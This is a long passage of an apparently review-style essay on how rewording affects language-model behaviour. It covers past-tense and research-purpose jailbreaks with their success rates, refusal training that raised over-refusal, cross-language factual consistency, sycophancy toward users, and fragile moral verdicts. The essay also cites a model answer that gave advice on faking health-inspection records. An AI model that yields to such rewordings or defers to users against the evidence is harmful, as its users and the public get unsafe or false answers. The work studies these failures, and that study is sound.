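The 88% for GPT-4o is the share of past-tense requests that got an unsafe answer at least once in 20 tries. On the first try, the figure was 57%. The 1% for direct requests appears to come from sending each request once, so it should be compared with the 57%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken mixing one-try and 20-try figures to comparing a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the old one's three-year rate.

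Repeating the direct requests 20 times would have shown how often repetition alone produces a failure. If GPT-4o had a 1% chance of failing each time it received a direct request, it would fail at least once in 20 tries on about 18% of the requests. One failure in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of about 5%, which could produce at least one failure in 20 tries on as many as 64% of requests. The 88% is therefore hard to interpret without that control, but the first-try figure of 57% can be interpreted without it.

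In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repetition by sending 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B, an old and small model. A judge model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. It found no failures with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request it found at least one failure for half of the requests. A program that only looked for refusal phrases counted a failure for every request, although some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated.

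The two GPT-4o figures also show that the model refused some requests much more consistently than others. If it had a 57% chance of complying with every past-tense request on each try, it would have complied with practically all of them within 20 tries, but it never complied with 12. Most models complied close to 100% of the time on malware, fraud, economic harm and government decisions, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that requests in the second group contain more conspicuous words, which may be enough to trigger a refusal in any tense.

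### Training on the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on short refusals to 394 past-tense questions based on 50 of the harmful requests. They added ordinary conversations to limit over-refusal and tested the model on the other 50 requests.

When refusals made up 2% of the training examples, the 20-try failure rate was 24%, compared with 74% for the original model. When they made up 5%, it was zero. But the model also refused harmless requests on similar topics more often. This over-refusal rate rose from 3% to 6% when refusals made up 2% of the examples, to 22% at 5%, and to 61% at 30%.

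The experiment shows that a lack of past-tense examples was a large part of the problem and that the model could learn to refuse such questions, but not that it learned to recognize harm in the past tense. The harmless requests matched the harmful ones by topic but were not a set of ordinary history questions. A model that had learned to refuse any question about past crimes could therefore do fairly well on this test and still refuse to tell a student how bootleggers avoided the police during Prohibition.

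*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) repeated the past-tense test on four small open models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Failure rates ranged from 28% for OLMo 2 7B to 51% for Qwen2.5 7B. Training Qwen on data containing 30% refusals reduced its failure rate to zero, but raised its refusal rate on a difficult set of harmless prompts from 12.9% to 98.5%. A more targeted method reduced Qwen's failure rate to 8%, but Qwen still refused 70.5% of the harmless prompts.

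### Models from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI (2025) tested its own models and Anthropic's in a joint exercise between the two companies. One test presented each of 60 prohibited questions in about 20 variants, including the past tense. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most variants but were weakest against the past tense. OpenAI's o3 resisted past-tense questions better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed much more consistently. OpenAI gave no separate failure rate for the past tense. It also found many grading errors when it checked the answers by hand, especially for the Claude models, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

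Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested newer models on 60 prompts about harms relevant to West Africa, such as local frauds, election interference and homemade guns. They wrote each prompt in several tenses, in English and Hausa, and collected one answer to each version, so repeated sampling does not inflate the rates. The English results show the effect of tense separately from that of language.

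| Model | Unsafe, present tense | Unsafe, past tense | Unsafe, future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.3% | 83.3% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3% | 91.7% | 58.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60.0% | 85.0% | 43.3% |

GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 23 of the 60 prompts when they were in the present tense and to 50 when they were in the past tense. At least 27 prompts therefore went from a safe answer to an unsafe one, too many to put down to chance. Across both languages and all three models, the unsafe rate was 60.0% for the present tense, 84.4% for the past and 42.8% for the future.

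The high rates in the present tense make these results hard to compare with the earlier ones. Some prompts are about cheating in exams or avoiding tax, which models may treat as less serious than most JailbreakBench requests. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also applied a strict standard, although it agreed with human labels on 86.7% of a sample. The results are good evidence that tense still affected leading models in late 2025, but not that those models were less safe than GPT-4o.

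The future tense lowered the unsafe rate here, but in the 2024 tests it raised the rate well above that of direct requests for most models. Those tests used 20 tries in the future tense and apparently only one direct try, which probably explains part of the difference. The requests also differed, and a prediction may contain less usable detail than an account of a past event.

The 2026 evidence on tense comes from image generators. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports that they are also more vulnerable to prompts in the past tense than in the future tense, but the published rates are inconsistent. Getting comparable figures for 2026 text models would require repeating the original test on them.

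### Missed intent or a different question

A model that refuses a request in the present tense but answers it in the past tense may have failed to generalize, because it did not detect the same intent in the new wording. It may instead have treated the past-tense version as more innocent because that version asks about history. This would be a response to a real difference between the requests, though the model might give that difference too much weight.

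Some of the rewriting did change the request. A command to write something harmful could become a question about how people had done such things, which could be answered without producing the piece of writing. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) offers evidence from outside the study of tense that this kind of change matters. Researchers rewrote refused prompts to change what a full answer would provide. Models always complied with 263 of the 265 rewritten prompts, compared with about 29 expected if the rewriting had made no difference.

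When the o1 models gave unsafe answers, summaries of their reasoning often described the request as one that might be harmful, then treated its reference to the past as grounds for answering. These summaries are only suggestive, since they may not give the real reason for the decision. The answers were often less specific than those of earlier models. For example, some gave general information about how to write an article instead of the harmful article in the original request.

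The content of an answer is better evidence of whether the model made a mistake. Two examples that OpenAI published as failures show how much that content can vary. Asked about the past promotion of racism, Claude Opus 4 listed segregation laws, propaganda and pseudoscience, much as a history textbook might. Asked about restaurants that had deceived health inspectors, o4-mini gave detailed advice on hiding violations and faking records, most of which would still be usable today. The first answer may well be acceptable, but the second helps with the original harmful request.

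The difference between judges in the 2024 study also suggests that some of the counted failures may have been harmless historical overviews. Llama 3, which was instructed to call an answer unsafe only if it contained specific details, counted failures on 65% of the requests to GPT-4o, while GPT-4 counted them on 88%. Even 65% is far above the 1% for direct requests, so harmless history probably does not explain most of the effect.

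A better test would use two sets of questions about the past, one about obsolete methods and one about methods that still work. Graders who could not see the questions would mark whether each answer contained instructions usable today. A model that correctly identified the risk could answer the first set fully but should leave the working details out of its answers to the second. A model that gave full details for both sets would be relying too heavily on the historical frame or failing to identify the risk.

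To distinguish these two explanations, testers could add to the past-tense question a statement that the user intends to do the same thing now. A model that had helped because the question seemed purely historical should now refuse, while one that still helped would be failing to recognize a stated intent. The statement would need to avoid familiar warning phrases, since those alone might cause a refusal.

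Attention heads are model components that pass information between parts of a text. Park and colleagues identified heads that seemed to be involved only when the past tense produced an unsafe answer. Switching off these heads reduced the failure rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with about 1 or 2 points for randomly chosen heads. A simple classifier could distinguish past from present tense with 77% accuracy using the activity of one head in Llama 3.1 8B.

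Park and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes the harm, but that the tense signal prevents the refusal. The experiment supports the claim that tense affects the decision, but the claim about recognizing harm is weaker because it relies on earlier research about how models represent harmfulness. Switching off the heads also left most of the failures. In Llama, for example, the failure rate fell from 42% to 29%.

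### When style and purpose should count

Changes of style and stated purpose range from details that should be irrelevant to facts that should reverse a decision. Putting a request in verse should not change how much dangerous information the answer contains. A stated plan to kill someone should matter a great deal, as in the knife-whittling example from *Claude's Constitution*. Most of the difficult cases fall between these two.

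Under published rules, how much purpose matters depends on the possible harm. According to thezvi's summary of OpenAI's February 2025 rules, the exception for transforming user-supplied text covers restricted content, such as dangerous information, but not sexual content involving minors. Another category, sensitive content, is acceptable in appropriate contexts. A medical or historical purpose could therefore justify a graphic description but not instructions for a weapon.

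Askell and Carlsmith say in Anthropic's rules that context and stated reasons can make Claude more or less willing to help. In their example, Claude may give a user who asks about the maximum dose of a medicine more latitude when it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people can falsely claim such roles. They also ask Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the best response for that group. Because anyone can type such a claim, it changes the likely makeup of the group somewhat but doesn't rule out people who would misuse the answer.

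These rules suggest a rough scale for designing tests.

| What changes | How much it should matter | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Verse, slang or formal prose | Not at all, if the request is otherwise the same | Invariance |
| Past tense | Little, if the answer would be just as usable today | Invariance, graded on usable help |
| A fictional setting | It can change the form of the answer, but does not make working instructions safer | Invariance, graded on usable help |
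| An unverified research purpose or job | Somewhat for moderate risks, very little for extreme ones | Depends on the policy |
| Good evidence of a professional role | More, if the role makes a harmless use likely | Directional |
| A stated plan to harm someone | Enough to turn help into refusal | Directional |

Few studies test style alone, because many change other things at the same time. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026) reported that 31 models gave unsafe answers to 3.84% of the original prompts and 55.75% of prompts overall. However, its literary and scholarly rewrites also added an interpretive task, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of style. Zhou and colleagues' simpler change, indirect framing, led to new unsafe answers for at most a few percent of requests in the models for which they reported it separately.

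A stated purpose can still lead recent models to comply with harmful requests. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports that presenting one harmful request as graduate-level research got full compliance from both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first try. The study had only five conversations per model, too few to establish how often this happens. In a much larger test, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that a single persuasive message succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% on Claude Fable 5.1.

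Too little sensitivity to purpose can also be a fault. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) used system prompts, written by GPT-5, that described a user or setting and were meant to make a model more or less willing to answer. These prompts very rarely turned an answer into a refusal, which the paper attributes to safety training making refusals highly stable. One prompt described an after-school homework program for children. Some answers suitable for adults should change in that setting, so stability is not necessarily a sign of good judgment.

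A test of purpose could therefore vary the strength of the evidence across more than two prompts. For the question about a medicine's maximum dose, one version could give no context, another could include an unverified claim to be a doctor, and a third could use the system prompt of a hospital service open only to verified staff. The model should become more forthcoming as the evidence improves. For a request to help make a weapon capable of mass killing, the same changes in context should make no difference.

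## Honest answers and moral verdicts under rewording

Rewording can also test whether a model answers questions truthfully. Tests of refusals mainly check whether the model gave usable help. For answers to questions, truth, consistency and honesty are separate properties, and a rewording test directly measures only consistency.

### Accuracy, consistency and honesty

An answer is accurate if it is true. A model is consistent if it gives the same answer to equivalent questions, and honest if its answer matches what it believes, even when that belief is mistaken. Anthropic's rule that Claude should assert only what it believes is a standard of honesty, while most factual benchmarks measure accuracy.

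Suppose a tester asks whether an earthworm cut in half becomes two worms, then asks whether cutting an earthworm in two produces a second worm. The right answer to both is no, though many people think otherwise. The table shows five imaginary models.

| What the model takes to be true | First wording | Second wording | Accurate | Consistent | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
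| Yes, by mistake | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| No | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Yes, by mistake | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Nothing settled | no | yes | once | no | unclear |

The model with no settled view has made an error, because it gave different answers to two wordings of the same question. But it hasn't necessarily lied. It may have guessed both times, or learned the fact in a form that only one of the wordings elicits.

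Two of the models say yes both times. One is honestly mistaken and the other is lying, but their answers are identical, so more rewordings of the same kind would not tell them apart. Telling them apart requires independent evidence of what a model takes to be true, such as how it answers when nothing in the prompt favors either side, or whether its answer depends on who will see it. Its internal activations may also help. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) trains a simple classifier on activations to test whether a model has the relevant information before it answers. A positive result would show that the information was available, but not that the model used it.

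### From ParaRel to chat models

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models give the same factual answer when a fill-in-the-blank sentence is reworded. Its test set, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace. For example, a model should name the same network whether the sentence says that *Homeland* "premiered on" it or "originally aired on" it. The researchers measured consistency as the share of pattern pairs that a model completed the same way, using only the 31 relations that allow a single right answer.

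BERT-large gave the right answer to 48.1% of the original sentences, and its consistency was 61.1%. It answered correctly in every wording for only 29.5% of the facts. A program that always gave the most common answer for each relation was 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate. Similarly, a program that refuses everything would pass an invariance test on harmful requests.

Consistency was still weak evidence of knowledge. BERT-large was 65.2% consistent on facts it got right in at least one wording and 48.1% consistent on the rest. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) later applied the same method to models trained on several languages.

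Recent chat models still make mistakes when someone rewords a factual question. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a small model to write equivalent rewordings that make another model answer wrongly. Larger models made fewer errors on a single rewording but still failed on some of the worst ones. Because the method searches for failures, its results are better evidence that failures exist than of how often ordinary users would encounter them.

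### Truthfulness across languages

There is more evidence on translation. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 English questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. For *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025), professional translators put the benchmark into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. The researchers tested 12 open models, six of which had been trained as chat assistants. The table gives the percentage of the chat models' answers that a judge model, trained for the task, rated truthful.

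| Model | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 84.0 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0 | 66.2 | 61.2 | 55.6 | 40.6 |
| Average of six chat models | 76.5 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 55.1 |

The judge's agreement with people was lower in Basque (a kappa of 0.60, against 0.74 in English), so the size of the Basque gap is uncertain. But human reviewers also found a gap. On the same 100 questions, they rated 67% of Llama 3 70B's English answers truthful and 48% of its Basque answers.

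The six base models, which had no chat training, seemed to show the opposite pattern. Llama 3.1 70B scored 48.0% in English and 62.5% in Spanish. TruthfulQA counts answers like "I have no comment" as truthful, and the base models gave them much more often in Spanish, which raised their scores. They rarely gave such answers in Basque, where all six answered that an earthworm cut in half becomes two new worms.

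Testing only true statements can also be misleading. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made four false versions of each by swapping the subject or the object. They translated all 2,500 statements into eight languages and asked five models, most of them small, to label each one true or false. On true statements alone, Llama 3.1 8B looks better in Korean, where it accepted 88.4%, than in English, where it accepted 80.1%. But it rejected only 24.8% of the false statements with a randomly swapped subject in Korean, compared with 69.5% in English.

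Youden's *J*, used earlier for refusals, is here the share of true statements accepted minus the share of false ones accepted. For Llama it is 0.801 − 0.305 ≈ 0.50 in English and 0.884 − 0.752 ≈ 0.13 in Korean. Much of Llama's apparent knowledge in Korean was therefore a tendency to answer "true". For Gemini 2.5 Flash, *J* fell only from 0.56 to 0.46, though Gemini had the advantage of having written the sentences itself.

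### The same exam in Persian and English

Larger models can have nearly equal accuracy in two languages and still answer many questions differently in each. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) tested four models on 433 four-option multiple-choice questions on electrical and computer engineering, in the original Persian and in English.

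| Model | Right in English | Right in Persian | Right in only one language | Same wrong option in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.6% | 79.2% | 14.3% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 78.3% | 13.6% | 11.1% |
| Grok 4 | 73.0% | 70.4% | 19.6% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.1% | 71.4% | 17.3% | 12.2% |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. GPT-5 answered 315 questions (72.7%) correctly in both languages and chose the same option in both for 83.4%. The difference, 10.6% after rounding, must be questions on which it chose the same wrong option twice. That is about 46 of the 56 questions it got wrong in both languages. Two random wrong guesses would match only a third of the time, so most of these errors were stable and would not show up in a comparison of the two languages.

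Translation errors probably explain little of the disagreement between languages, since only five questions changed from right to wrong in the same direction for three or more models. Random variation could explain more. The researchers asked each question only once per language, so they couldn't measure how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. They also left web search available, which could have given a model different information each time.

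*Fair Fact-Checking* measures consistency as the share of claims a model gets right in English that it also gets right in another language, so a mistake repeated in both languages doesn't count as consistent. On the Iranian exams, that share would be about 90% for GPT-5 (315 of 349 questions) and 88% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (271 of 308).

When a model answers a question correctly in English but wrongly in Japanese, the wrong answer may be a failure of recall rather than a deliberate falsehood. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model may be able to recall a fact in only some languages. They told models to work through a question in another language before answering in the original one. On facts that appear in Wikipedia in all 13 languages of one test, reasoning in the question's own language raised accuracy by 7 percentage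 points, while letting the model choose a language after considering where the fact came from raised it by 16 points.

Larger models do not entirely remove such differences. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that several models with more than 20 billion parameters still answered trivia questions unevenly across languages. Accuracy and consistency can also improve separately. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages and found that the method that improved accuracy most was not the one that improved consistency most.

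### Sycophancy as a failed invariance test

To test for sycophancy, a researcher keeps the question fixed and changes only the user's stated opinion. If the opinion gives no information about the right answer, the model's answer should stay the same.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is an influential early study of this kind. It found that models shifted their answers when users disagreed, according to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). The same review cites a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophantic behavior in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases. The model changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases, so the 58.2% figure is a poor measure of how often sycophancy made an answer worse.

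In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They began with multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly, then added a sentence supporting a wrong option. To make the test harder, they chose the wrong option that another model had ranked most plausible. They also varied the source of this support, from the user or a friend to a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool.

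All four models sometimes abandoned a correct answer because the user believed a wrong one, but they did this much more often when an apparently credible source made the same claim. When the user and the source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's option, so sycophancy toward the user can't fully explain the changes.

The researchers then came closer to testing honesty by changing who would see the answer. The model learned either that the user would see it and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. If the model had the right answer and was only deferring to the user, it should have given that answer to the grader. But the user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions, and separate checks showed that the models understood who would see their answers.

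This is evidence against deliberate flattery, but the instructions in both conditions said that the score depended only on factual correctness. That may have removed any incentive to flatter the user, even when the user was watching. The model could also have kept agreeing in private out of habit, with no change in its judgment of the facts.

Models may agree with users partly because they are unsure of the answer, as *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) argues. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), many answers that were uncertain at first changed to the wrong answer the user had suggested. With reasoning switched on, this happened to 56.1% of such answers from Qwen and 39.8% of those from Doubao. A model that has no firm answer is not lying when it accepts a suggestion, though it may be too easily persuaded.

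### When a user's opinion is evidence

A user's statement should sometimes change the answer. Suppose a model considers "no" 90% likely on a yes-or-no question, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the user says "yes". If such users are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the odds in favor of "no" become

9 × (0.20/0.80) = 2.25,

or a probability of about 69%. The model should be less confident but still answer no. If the user is a specialist who is right 95% of the time, the odds become

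9 × (0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.47,

or about 32%, and the model should change its answer. Under these assumptions, the answer should change only when the user's reliability is higher than the model's confidence.

An unsupported "I think it's yes" is usually a weak reason for a model to change its answer, and repeating it doesn't make it stronger. A relevant document, a flaw in the model's argument or a fact about the user's own life can be a strong reason. Whether the model was right to change its answer depends on the evidence it had at the time, even if a good source turns out to be wrong or a bad guess turns out to be right.

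Shapira and colleagues found that models responded to the apparent strength of the evidence, following a source more often when the prompt gave its past accuracy as 90% than when it gave 50% or 20%. But a user's report that a lookup tool had returned an answer swayed most models nearly as much as a real tool result did, even though anyone can type such a report, just as anyone can claim to be a doctor.

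A test that only rewards resistance to the user has the same weakness as a test made up only of harmful requests. Shapira and colleagues compared models on a mix of true and false suggestions. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from an unsupported user and 27% of those from a credible source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus would do much better on a test of resistance alone, but it did less to distinguish good evidence from bad. Its adoption rate rose only 6 points when the source was credible, compared with 20 for Sonnet.

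The two kinds of persuasion also seem to depend on some of the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In two small open models, the researchers zeroed 1,000 weights that contributed to sycophantic answers. The models then gave in to users less often, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples. The two behaviors therefore appear to be related but not identical.

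### Agreement with a choice of cat name

For some questions, the user's preference is part of the answer. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. Parikh tested both options in every decision, so a model's own preference for one would cancel out.

When the user said they had settled on an option, agreement rose by an average of 24 percentage points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. This isn't necessarily a fault. Someone who has settled on the name Luna for their cat probably likes it, which is a good reason to think it the better name. The argument is weaker for a choice between two jobs, where liking an option is only one of several considerations.

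The effect of small changes in phrasing is harder to justify. In one version of the test, models agreed 27.3 points more often when a statement ended in "maybe?" than when it ended in "right?". Many newer models agreed less with "right?" than with a neutral question, but still agreed more when the user plainly stated a preference. GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement fell by 28 points with "right?" and rose by 48 when the user had settled on the option. Both phrasings reveal what the user wants to hear, so a general resistance to flattering the user should have affected both. These models may have learned to resist a particular phrase, possibly through training against sycophancy.

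Whether the same models look almost neutral or strongly resistant also depends on the neutral question used for comparison. Adding "right?" lowered agreement by an average of 7.1 points compared with asking whether an option was "the better choice", by 1.4 points compared with a question that named both options, and by 17.0 points compared with asking whether the user should "go with" an option.

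### Moral verdicts and who tells the story

Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so it is hard to test whether a model's verdicts are accurate. Consistency is easier to measure by comparing the model's verdicts on two versions of a story, provided both versions deserve the same verdict.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of each. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, giving 129,156 judgments in all.

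| Kind of change | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Adding a sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | Adding that most people think the narrator overreacted | 10.8% |
| Point of view | Retelling the story in the third person | 24.3% |

For 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same under surface edits but changed with the point of view. Across all three kinds of edit, 58% of the verdict changes reversed the judgment of whether the narrator was to blame.

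To estimate the noise floor, the researchers ran each original dilemma three times. The three verdicts were not all the same in 8.3% of cases, so they treat the 7.5% for surface edits as noise. However, the models judged each altered version only once. If a model has a small probability *q* of giving an unusual verdict, three runs will disagree about 3*q* of the time, but a single new run will differ from the usual verdict only about *q* of the time. A fairer floor might therefore be around 3%, which would mean surface edits had a small real effect. Point-of-view changes had an effect well above either figure.

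It is much less clear that the change of narrator caused the changes in verdict. One of the two point-of-view versions kept the story in the first person but removed references to the forum, asked "Am I at fault?" instead of the forum's usual question, and used different answer labels. It still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version, so most of the effect appeared without a change of narrator.

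The wording of the instructions could explain much of it. In a separate test on 100 of the original dilemmas, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 22.5%. A change of format alone can therefore have a large effect, though these rates are not directly comparable with the others because this sample had equal numbers of each verdict and therefore more close cases.

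Even a rewording that changes only the narrator might matter to the verdict. The argument for expecting the same verdict is that fault in a quarrel does not depend on who describes it. But a first-person account comes from someone with an interest in the outcome, so it is weaker evidence for the same facts. If a narrator writes "I asked politely", a careful reader may wonder whether the other person would agree. The reader has less reason for doubt if the same claim appears in a neutral third-person account.

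Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites could change how the story conveys intent or social distance. Two reviewers agreed that all 100 altered dilemmas they checked kept the central conflict, but one reported unintended changes in 19 of them and the other in 8. After the point-of-view changes, models blamed one side alone less often and both or neither more often. A simple bias toward the narrator doesn't seem to explain this, because it should have made the main person's share of the blame rise once the story was in the third person.

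A better test of whether a model favors the narrator would have each party describe the same dispute. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which models supported both opposing perspectives in nearly half of the forum's cases. If a model tells each party that the other is solely to blame, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong.

Some inconsistency may come from real uncertainty. Verdicts that only the other party was at fault changed 8.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% for verdicts that everyone was at fault. In a close case, either verdict might be defensible, and a model that explained why the case was close would mislead users less than one that gave firm but different answers to different people.

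### What a yes-or-no answer combines

A model may also contradict itself because of the way it has to answer. Someone who approves of an action should say yes to "Do you approve?" and no to "Do you oppose?", but language models often give the same reply to both. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) examined why in about 1.35 million trials, using 20 moral dilemmas and ten models in 23 configurations.

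A "yes" answer could reflect the model's verdict, a preference for the word "yes", or a preference for its position in the list of options. To separate these, Huang asked whether the model approved of an action in some prompts and whether it opposed the action in others, and listed "yes" first in half the prompts and "no" first in the other half. Let *d* be the probability that the model endorses an action when endorsing it requires "yes", minus the probability when endorsing it requires "no". A model whose verdict does not depend on the form of the question has *d* = 0.

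If *d*₁ is the result with "yes" printed first and *d*₂ the result with "no" first, then

position effect = (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2

and

word effect = (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2.

The position effect and the word effect add up to *d*₁, which an ordinary test with "yes" printed first would measure. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the position effect was −0.21 and the word effect was −0.70, so *d*₁ was −0.91. The negative signs mean that the model favored the last option and the word "no". With "no" printed first, its result would be −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49.

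Answering no to both questions does not by itself prove a contradiction, because a neutral person could reasonably do so. But neutrality cannot explain why the result depends so much on the order of the options.

The word effect still doesn't separate the word "yes" from the act of giving an affirmative verdict. To separate them, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B, and varied which label stood for which verdict, the order of the options and the direction of the question. Verdict attachment is the preference for the affirmative verdict that remained after balancing these three factors.

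| Model, without reasoning | Ordinary test | Position effect | Word effect | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.33 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

Luna had the largest verdict attachment of any model, and the attachment remained when Huang used other labels. Yet Luna would pass an ordinary test, which would pick out Sonnet as the most biased model. In the yes-or-no test, a pull toward the word "no" may have canceled out Luna's attachment. Another possible explanation is that the two formats produce different behavior, since one Gemini model favored opposite positions in the two tests.

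Reasoning reduced some but not all of these effects. It moved Sonnet 4.5's ordinary result 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's ordinary result hardly changed as its reasoning effort increased, but its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

Huang also let the models state their decision in their own words and had two judge models record which course of action they chose. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, and they never recorded opposite decisions for the same answer. These decisions agreed well with numerical ratings of the same actions (median correlation 0.87). For these dilemmas at least, most models had a fairly stable view, but their answer to a single yes-or-no question could easily differ from it. However, the dilemmas were well known and their wording was fixed, so the results do not show whether the models would keep the same views if the story were retold.

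## What failures show about the reasons for refusing

If a model refuses a request and then helps with a reworded version, its refusal may still have had something to do with harm. Word matching is one possible explanation for the change, but there are several others. BERT's inference errors did seem to come from matching words, but McCoy and colleagues had sentence pairs built to expose that shortcut, and refusal tests usually provide no such evidence.

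### From a flip to a cause

Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The two prompts call for the same response.
2. The model refused one and helped with the other, and the difference was not chance.
3. If the model had refused because it recognized the harm, it would have refused both.
4. So it refused only because of the wording.

Testers can check whether the prompts are equivalent and whether the difference was due to chance. The assumption that a model would have refused both times if it had recognized the harm is much less safe. The model might recognize harm in one wording and miss it in another, or recognize it in both and refuse only once. A change in the model's response shows that the wording affected its decision, but concluding that harm had no effect goes too far.

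Matching words therefore has at least five rivals, and each predicts something that testers can look for.

| Explanation | What else testers should find |
|---|---|
| The model was matching words | It refuses harmless requests that contain the same words |
| It did not understand the variant | It also does badly on harmless requests in the same form |
| It recognized the harm but did not act on it | It calls the variant harmful when asked, or its activations show signs of recognition |
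| It took the variant for a different request | Its answer fits that other request, and it refuses once the user rules that reading out |
| The flip was noise | Repeating the original prompt produces about as many flips |
| It is unstable on all prompts | Its answers to harmless requests change about as often when someone rewords them |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and which ones apply probably varies by model. For example, repeating prompts nearly rules out noise for GPT-4o-mini, but that model also flipped on reworded harmless prompts, as expected if it is generally unstable. Most of Llama 3.1 8B's answers in Somali were unclear, which suggests poor understanding. Many past-tense questions are different requests from the originals.

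Recognition without action is the hardest to test, because an unsafe answer looks the same whether or not the model recognized the harm. *OpenSafeIntent* tried to test for it with its follow-up question, but asking about a prompt may change how the model treats it. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of recognition inside the model.

### Computing a harmfulness direction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called activations. To find a harmfulness direction, researchers choose one layer and one position in the prompt, and record the activations there for many harmful and many harmless prompts. They then average each group and subtract one average from the other. If *μ*(H) is the harmful average and *μ*(N) the harmless one, the direction is

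*v* = (*μ*(H) − *μ*(N)) / ‖*μ*(H) − *μ*(N)‖.

Dividing by the length of the difference gives *v* a length of 1. A prompt *x* with activations *h*(*x*) then has the harmfulness score

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*,

which means multiplying each activation by the matching number in *v* and adding the results.

Real models have thousands of activations per token, but the calculation works the same way with two. Suppose the harmful average is (4, 3) and the harmless average is (1, −1). Dividing their difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 4.8 and the harmless average −0.2. A harmful prompt in Swahili with activations (2, 1) would score 2.0, well below the harmful average. If the model refused only when the score exceeded 3, it would answer this prompt, even though the score is well above the harmless average.

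### Refusal in 23 languages

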